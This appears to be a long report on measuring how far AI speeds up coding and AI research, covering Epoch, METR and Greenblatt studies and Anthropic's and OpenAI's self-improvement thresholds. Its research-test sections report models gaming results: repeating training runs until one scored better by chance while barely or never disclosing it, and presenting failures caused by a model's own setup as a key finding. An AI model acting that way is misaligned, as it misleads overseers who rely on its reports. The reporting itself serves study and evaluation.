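Epoch AI tried to measure uplift without asking the engineers. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each merged change and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would have needed to produce it without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

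In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, compared with 2% a year earlier. No one could do that much in a day without help. The 2% figure comes from only 101 days, so it represents about two days. In the third quarter of 2025, with 422 days of data, the share was 0.7%.

The estimates give only an upper limit on the time saved, and they are also imprecise. For the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. As a result, many days could fall on either side of the 24-hour line.

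The method can also miss uplift. About three quarters of the days early in the second quarter of 2026 had less than 12 hours of estimated work, but some engineers may have spent part of those days on private code, planning or reviewing. A day with eight hours of estimated work might be eight hours of ordinary coding, or two hours of work with AI and six hours of meetings.

### What the measures reveal about full automation

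In the example used to explain the Automated Coder (AC), a lab produces 100 units of coding with engineers alone and 300 with engineers and AIs together. A second lab could have the same output even if its AIs could not do one necessary task at all. The usual measures could be identical in both labs.

| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 100% | 100% |
| Lines per engineer, compared with before AI | 8x | 8x |
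| Coding uplift | 3x | 3x |
| Output if the engineers leave | 110 | 0 |
| Does the lab have an AC? | Yes | No |

AI can write 100% of the code in the second lab if the missing task is something like deciding how to structure a program, because that task doesn't itself produce code.

The share of code written by AI is most useful as a measure when it is low. If engineers still write half of their important code by hand, AI is probably worse or slower at that half. Once the share is close to 100%, it no longer reflects further progress. The amount of code can still grow as AI improves, but it also grows when AI writes longer programs or people build things they don't need.

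Uplift is harder to measure but can rule out more. If a lab's AIs could match its engineers without human help, the two groups could split the projects and together produce at least twice as much as the engineers alone. A lab with a true coding uplift well below 2x therefore probably doesn't have an AC, unless it has one that it barely uses. An uplift above 2x doesn't show that a lab has an AC. To find out, the lab would have to take its engineers off some projects for long enough to see whether the AIs could keep those projects going.

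## How current models do at writing, structuring and choosing

In 2026 several research groups gave AI agents whole projects to do with little human help. The agents got furthest when they could check their own code, and they did badly on open research questions. It is less clear how well they structure code, because few studies measure it directly.

### Huge programs that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on one class of software tasks. In this class, the AI needs few resources to test whether its program works, and it needs only ideas that are already on the internet. He thought this time horizon was about 20 times as long as the one on METR's tasks, and that a factor well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4.

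The figure of 20 is Greenblatt's judgment, not a measurement on a fixed set of tasks. He based it partly on other people's demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and partly on his own experiments. He picked two software projects for these experiments, mainly to find out what the models could do, and thought each would take 3 to 30 person-years. He has not said what the projects were, so others can't judge how typical they are.

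He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and tools, then ran the models in a system he had built to coordinate many agents. He occasionally had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to keep going, or get them to clean up their code. The models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. One of the programs roughly matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

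By Greenblatt's estimates of the projects' size, this is between 1% and a third of a project. His two projects are better evidence that AIs can make months of progress on massive tasks of this kind than that they can finish them, though he says in the title of his post that AIs can "often do" such tasks.

Models do better when their work is easy to check, because they can write tests and then keep changing the program until it passes. Several AIs can write tests separately in case one misunderstands the task. A bad decision wastes time but seldom ruins the project. AI companies can also train models on tasks like these. Testing and revising works less well for software that can't be improved one piece at a time, such as a system that runs on many computers at once.

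Greenblatt thought the models' time horizon was much shorter at 90% success than at 50%, and he expected the 90% horizon to be closer to hours or days than to months even at the end of 2026. He also noted that most of the variation in success is between tasks, so an AI that fails at a project will often fail again on a second attempt.

Easy-to-check tasks make up little of a lab's research. They include writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification and building a well-specified internal tool. Speeding up a full-size training run usually isn't one, because checking a change requires another expensive run. Greenblatt thought time horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, which makes them 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easy-to-check ones. If Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google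 is right, the gap is much wider.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A program can pass every test and still be badly organized. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a shared project accepts, are best placed to notice this.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had maintainers review AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software that is normally scored by automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Because maintainers sometimes reject good code, the researchers mixed in human-written changes that they knew to be good. After correcting for those rejections, they estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed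 the tests.

Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality and others because they broke something else or didn't do their main job, which the tests had failed to catch. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what AI can do. It also found weak evidence that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than benchmark scores.

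Records from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, cover far more changes but are harder to interpret. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 changes that AI agents proposed to 116,211 projects. It also cites a study of the same data in which projects rejected 46% of the agents' fixes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that projects accept changes made with Claude Code less often than human-written changes, even when the same people submit both.

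A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes agents wrote to make software run faster. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of earlier agent changes accepted 33% of these changes, while projects that had accepted over 90% accepted 84%. Code quality may explain some of this difference, since agents do better in some codebases than in others. But *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found maintainers who refused to review AI code on principle, or who closed a change only because it looked AI-made. Most of the closures in that study came with no explanation. METR's sample is much smaller, but its maintainers judged the code itself, so it is better evidence of quality.

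### Building on code that agents wrote

Good structure helps later, when somebody has to change the code. Two experiments in 2026 compared how well agents could build on code written by other agents and on code written by people.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. They deleted the code inside some functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and had an agent write replacements. They kept only the replacements that passed the existing tests, then asked an agent to make a further change, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human original.

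The second change failed more often on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop in success rate was 13.1 percentage points, and the average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). However, when only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on agent-written code in 36% of cases.

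In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. They had each agent do every later task in a sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. This gave 1,996 pairs of results.

| What the agent inherited from its own earlier work | Success at the next task, compared with building on the developers' code |
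|---|---|
| All cases | 5.6 points lower |
| Code that already failed earlier tests | 7.6 points lower |
| Code that passed all earlier tests, where the next task was not already solved | 2.7 points higher (95% interval from 0.5 lower to 6.1 higher) |

When agents built on their own code, two thirds of the codebases they started from were already failing earlier tests. Agents rarely fixed these failures, and only 1.9% of the tasks that started from failing code ended with every test passing. But agent-written code that worked was no harder for the next agent to build on. Pan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from old mistakes rather than poor organization.

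This result may conflict less than it seems to with that of Patel and colleagues, whose agents did worse even on agent-written code that passed its tests. The best predictors of those failures were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, while standard measures of complexity explained little. Such differences are often mistakes that no test covered. Patel and colleagues also tested older models, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

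Neither experiment required much structuring of code. Patel and colleagues left the names and inputs of the deleted functions in place, so people had already decided how to divide the program. Half of the projects Pan and colleagues used had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the typical change was 17 lines in a single file. In both experiments the next programmer was an AI, which may have trouble with different things than a person would.

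There is little evidence on larger codebases. Greenblatt found that the code quality in his two big projects was low, although he later developed methods that he thought would have made it mostly acceptable. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites several studies in which AI-written code got worse as AIs kept modifying it. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) calls the long-term effect of coding agents on maintainability "largely unexplored". An Automated Coder would have to maintain a lab's whole codebase for as long as the lab used it, and a sequence of three small changes is weak evidence of whether an AI could do that.

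### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Choosing and interpreting experiments is harder to test, because no program can check whether a research plan is good. Epoch AI therefore graded models by hand on jobs its staff regularly do, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The graders scored the work against a list of what they would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the job to the AI.

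*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models met the standard for a contractor at analyzing a data center.

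On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses probably reinforce each other, since a model that rates its first attempt above an expert's work is less likely to try again.

A setup mistake can turn into a false finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. The code ran, but GPT-6 Astra had set such a low limit on the models' output that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own limit had caused them.

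In that round, published in October, the models generally did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next version gained 17 points and OpenAI's gained none.

The complete lack of passes partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept. It had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep producing few or no passes, even as AI improves. Epoch's staff also study frontier models rather than build them, so their work only partly resembles a lab's.

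### Agents on open research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to the work of a lab's researchers. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the expected data.

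For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and further credit for graphics processors. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and an author of the original paper then graded the result. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix only one software bug, in the system that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

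The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested these ideas poorly, trying them on small or artificial datasets and giving them up when the results were disappointing. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments.

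Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they ran the study. But in a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding system, failed in nearly all the same ways.

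A second test had a numerical goal, so it depended less on a grader's opinion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a model. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of that technique's improvement. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training.

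Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their reasoning records show that they knew this would inflate the results, but Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing and Sol didn't mention it at all. Anyone using their research would therefore have to check it carefully.

Newer models still failed to match the paper, even though it was probably in their training data. Fable 5.1 tried the published technique but dropped it after several bad results. It had the right idea, but either didn't implement it properly or didn't realize that a mistake might have caused the bad results.

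### Poor judgment or poor feedback

The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and the 2026 tests support their view. People explain the difference in two ways, which lead to different forecasts.

Some people think models lack judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, because it can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. Greenblatt suggests that models get their judgment mostly from pretraining, the early stage in which they learn from huge amounts of general data, except in fields where a lab trains them heavily. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

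The alternative is that AI progresses more slowly wherever success is hard to check, because labs have less to train on and the AI cannot correct itself as it works. Greenblatt sees a large drop in performance from tasks that an AI can check itself to tasks that only its developers can check, and a much smaller further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. This suggests that self-correction during the work matters more than feedback in training.

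A task that is easy to check but needs good ideas can help separate the two explanations. Greenblatt gave the same system of agents he used for his software projects the task of improving something in AI research that people had already optimized well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, compared with months on the software. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Easy checking was clearly not enough here, which supports the judgment explanation, though one task can't settle it.

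Owen and Bye's test is harder to classify. It had a clear score, but each attempt required an expensive training run, so the agents could not improve their method through thousands of quick trials.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers some support for the feedback explanation. Its AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later pointed out, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. If AI can recognize bad research more reliably than it can do good research, labs could use its verdicts as feedback in training. But every paper in the study was bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own work to better human work is another reason to doubt their verdicts.

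If poor judgment is the main obstacle, AI should automate code writing well before research. But the Automated Coder must also structure large codebases, which takes judgment, so it might arrive only shortly before an AI that can do the research too.

If the obstacle is poor feedback, it would hold back some parts of both coding and research. AI would automate research whose success is easy to measure reliably at about the same time as ordinary code writing. Agents have already beaten a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model, according to one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues list. Structuring code would come later, because its benefits may take years to appear. The rest of research could catch up quickly if labs found a good way to grade it.

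Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of explanation matters. The 40- to 60-fold gap between ordinary tasks inside AI companies and easy-to-check tasks is five to six doublings. At four months per doubling, performance on the company tasks would reach the March 2026 level for easy-to-check tasks in about two years. If the company tasks depend on judgment and performance on them improves two to three times more slowly, it would take three and a half to six years.

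AI may not need excellent judgment to speed up a lab's research a great deal. Greenblatt believes much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal work, so AIs that resemble very fast engineers with mediocre taste could help a lot while people supply the ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect fast progress on measurable goals such as efficiency, but they doubt this will lead to explosive progress across AI as a whole.

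## Anthropic's threshold: AI progress at twice the old pace

An AI with mediocre judgment can still speed up a lab's research, and Anthropic treats a large enough speedup as a warning sign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes abilities that would make its models more dangerous and commits the company to taking precautions as the models approach those abilities. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that does AI research.

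### From a junior researcher to the pace of the lab

In March 2025 the policy had two thresholds of this kind. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the higher one if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which roughly means making effective compute grow much faster.

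An Automated Coder must be able to replace a lab's whole coding staff. Replacing an entry-level researcher is easier in one way, because the AI has to match only one junior person, who would seldom get the hardest code. But the AI must also plan experiments and interpret the results, which an Automated Coder can leave to people.

It is also hard to tell whether an AI could do a job it has never been given. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence about the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that much of the company's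 case rested on non-public evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR's other objection was that the argument ignored how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. The policy that took effect in July 2026 covers this case. Its threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes as two conditions:

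1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The word "expects" means Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full year of fast progress, and "plausibly" means it doesn't have to prove what caused it.

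The higher threshold of 2025 also involved a factor of two, but its baseline was the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. It required two years of progress at that rate in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so twice the pace would be growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year. In the earlier rough calculation with Kwa's model, effective compute grew only 13-fold a year. If the two estimates measure the same thing, the old threshold would have required 2.7 times the pace in Kwa's model, rather than twice.

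### Measuring the effect instead of the job

An Automated Coder is hard to recognize because a lab sees only what its engineers and AIs produce together, and has to guess what either would produce alone. Anthropic's July test avoids this problem by measuring the joint result. The test also doesn't require the company to define what an entry-level researcher does, which is useful when AI keeps changing the job.

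Tests made of separate tasks also can't measure any further acceleration in progress once a model has passed them all. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy for its models.

Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on which earlier rate is used as the baseline. Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points in one year, 18 in the next and 30 in the third. Progress in the third year is twice as fast as the average of the first two, but only 1.67 times as fast as in the second. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate as the baseline, so the result depends on whether a single year counts as sustained.

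The measured pace also depends on the choice of index. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and relates them with an S-shaped curve like the one METR uses for time horizons. On such a curve, improving from 97% to 98% on a benchmark implies about the same gain in ability as improving from 50% to 60%. When models are close to perfect scores, a few questions can therefore change the measured pace substantially.

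Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained and used in a new way, working through a problem step by step before answering. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period includes those gains, the company needs a higher rate of progress to meet the test.

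### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on these questions comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

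They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. They also learned when each model became available to most employees. This date matters because a model can help build its successor long before the public sees it, or without ever being released.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the team held this view.

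The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it |
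| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR said most of the alternatives in the third row fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1x would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9x would put Anthropic far above its 2x threshold.

METR offered two explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and weaken the case for a doubling. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them with those developers' models could hide some of its progress.

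### A faster pace or one large jump

Part of the rise came with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's earlier models. If extra computing power caused the jump, progress might later slow toward its old pace. The same analysis suggests that Anthropic may optimize its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own version of the index.

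A single jump cannot fully explain the faster pace, because scores kept rising quickly afterward. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still attribute the pace to a jump at Mythos, but someone who also counts the internal models could not. Adding the newest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter tried combining the two explanations by having an AI redraw METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models. The new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available. The delay makes sense because a better model has to help with research before that research can improve the next model.

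These informal fits use a small number of models, but they show that progress could have accelerated considerably without reaching twice the old pace. The commenter guessed that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had reached about 2x only recently. If so, a single straight line fitted to the whole year understates the pace at the end.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

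METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. Other factors had probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Faster coding can directly speed up research in this way. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

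METR also had informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

The 80% is therefore a judgment by people who saw much more than they could publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that this evidence had been removed and to list the subjects it covered, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The competing explanations are also incomplete. In a passage dprkay quotes, the one an Anthropic researcher favored appears only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

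Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's progress would be valuable to its competitors. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether the doubling was due to AI, which is half of the policy's test.

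METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

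### Five verdicts on the threshold

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company as increasingly uncertain about the risks from autonomous AI.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

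No index of AI ability is precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's "early warning threshold". These judgments are consistent because progress can be fast enough to justify a warning before the models themselves are very dangerous.

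| Verdict | Has Anthropic met its threshold? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Not yet twice as fast |
| Private version of the same report | Probably just under 2x, but plausibly over |
| METR's review of that report, published in November | Plausibly yes, by mid-July |
| Anthropic's filing to go public | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Cotra, November 2026 | It appears to have crossed it already |

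Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted version. Cotra argues that METR's findings match the threshold's two conditions, because METR found that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason for the current pace.

The first step is uncertain, partly because Anthropic and METR use different baselines. Anthropic's is the fastest sustained rate in the past, while METR's main estimate compares the new rate with a single trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that part of this period may have been slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, but METR's finding is limited to well-specified tasks.

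Whether the second condition is met depends on how much of the doubling AI must account for. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That estimate falls short of the condition if AI must cause a doubling by itself, but meets it if progress must have doubled and AI must plausibly be the main cause. Cotra's summary of the policy fits the second reading better.

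On balance, Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, mainly because the policy requires only that Anthropic observe or expect that pace and that AI be a plausible cause. The phrase "may imminently meet" is hard to distinguish from expecting to meet the threshold. But if the policy required confidence that the pace of progress had more than doubled, the published estimates would not settle the question, because the main one is slightly below a factor of two and has a wide interval.

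The result surprised some people who follow these measures closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. If each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Since some of the speedup may have other causes, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

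Better algorithms also require experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes for simplicity that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress = √labor × √experiment compute

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, and because the human staff is growing no faster than before.

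This is a speedup of everything researchers do, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it serial labor acceleration. At 4x, a lab would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have all its technical staff work four times as fast without it. When Greenblatt wrote that post, he thought it very unlikely that AI at Anthropic was providing even a 4x speedup.

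By the same arithmetic, a lab could automate all of its coding and still be well below Anthropic's threshold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, instant coding makes them twice as fast, as in the ten-week experiment. Algorithms then improve √2, or about 1.41, times as fast, and overall progress becomes (1.41 + 1) / 2, or about 1.2, times as fast.

It could do better than 1.2x if easier coding changed how people worked, as it did for the researcher whose colleagues had been skipping experiments. But a tenfold speedup of labor means that ten days of work now takes one. If coding was only half of that work, AI must also have saved a great deal of time on the rest.

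### Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute

Tadepalli's case for giving AI less of the credit starts from a gap in METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train final models, but not in the compute used for experiments. The calculation above assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend.

Tadepalli argues that it almost certainly did not. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible lab gives them more processors for the tests. It would be strange for Anthropic not to respond to a huge rise in productivity.

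Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works this out with a model by Greenblatt:

software progress = labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by *K* and the lab also multiplies its R&D compute by *K*, software progress rises by a factor of *K*, because the exponents add up to 1. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for the other 45%. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 55% of 80%, or 44%. In the same model, doubling a lab's usual R&D compute without changing what AI does for its staff would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

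This matters for the second condition of Anthropic's test, which separates automation by AI from faster growth in computing power. With a pace of 1.9x and a share of 44%, AI's direct contribution would be only about 1.4x. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase was also an effect of AI. Cotra's summary of the policy doesn't show whether Anthropic would count it as part of AI's contribution.

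The calculation also assumes that Anthropic could add computing power in step with productivity. Processors are expensive, and using more of them for experiments leaves fewer for training and customers. If the company couldn't add that much, AI's share would be higher than 44%.

METR's published findings do not resolve the objection. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That could be because AI needs little extra computing power to speed up research, or because Anthropic can keep adding more computing power. The redacted material on bottlenecks might show which explanation is right.

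Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers 7 or 12 times as fast. By the *n*² rule that Lifland used for the superhuman coder, a researcher sped up 7 times is worth 49 ordinary ones. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier AI. By the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing that AI. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic researchers would agree.

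OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts both answers into a serial labor acceleration of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

The striking contrast with 7x is not quite fair. The OpenAI question compares new AI with older AI, and GPT-5.2 was already useful for coding, so the speedup over having no AI would be larger. The respondents also worked at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly above 1.3x.

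Google's progress also suggests that AI help is not now the main thing determining a lab's pace. If it were, a lab with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. Yet Google's newest models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, although Tadepalli had believed its internal models were weaker. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google may still trail on internal models.

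### Writing the code and leading the research

Anthropic has also charted how far AI has automated the company's research tasks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in the data. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps to have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

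Coding is much further along. By August 2026, Claude wrote what Anthropic called a "large majority" of the code merged into its main codebases. But when METR finished its work in October, AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured came mostly from AI helping with research that people still directed.

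Todd's dates require AI to move from helping to leading in well under a year, and then to finish the remaining tasks in about six months. Levels of automation put tasks in order but do not measure how far apart the levels are. Claude could pass through the coding levels quickly and then take much longer to begin deciding which experiments a lab should run.

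## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies also set thresholds for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's test depends on how fast the lab is progressing. The other two companies combine this kind of test with tests of whether AI can do a particular job.

### An engineer for every researcher

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for "AI self-improvement", meaning an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024.

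This wording dates from April 2025, when OpenAI separated self-improvement from a broader category called Model Autonomy. In August 2026, the company began rewriting the framework because a new model had come close to the top level for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still rating models as High or Critical in November.

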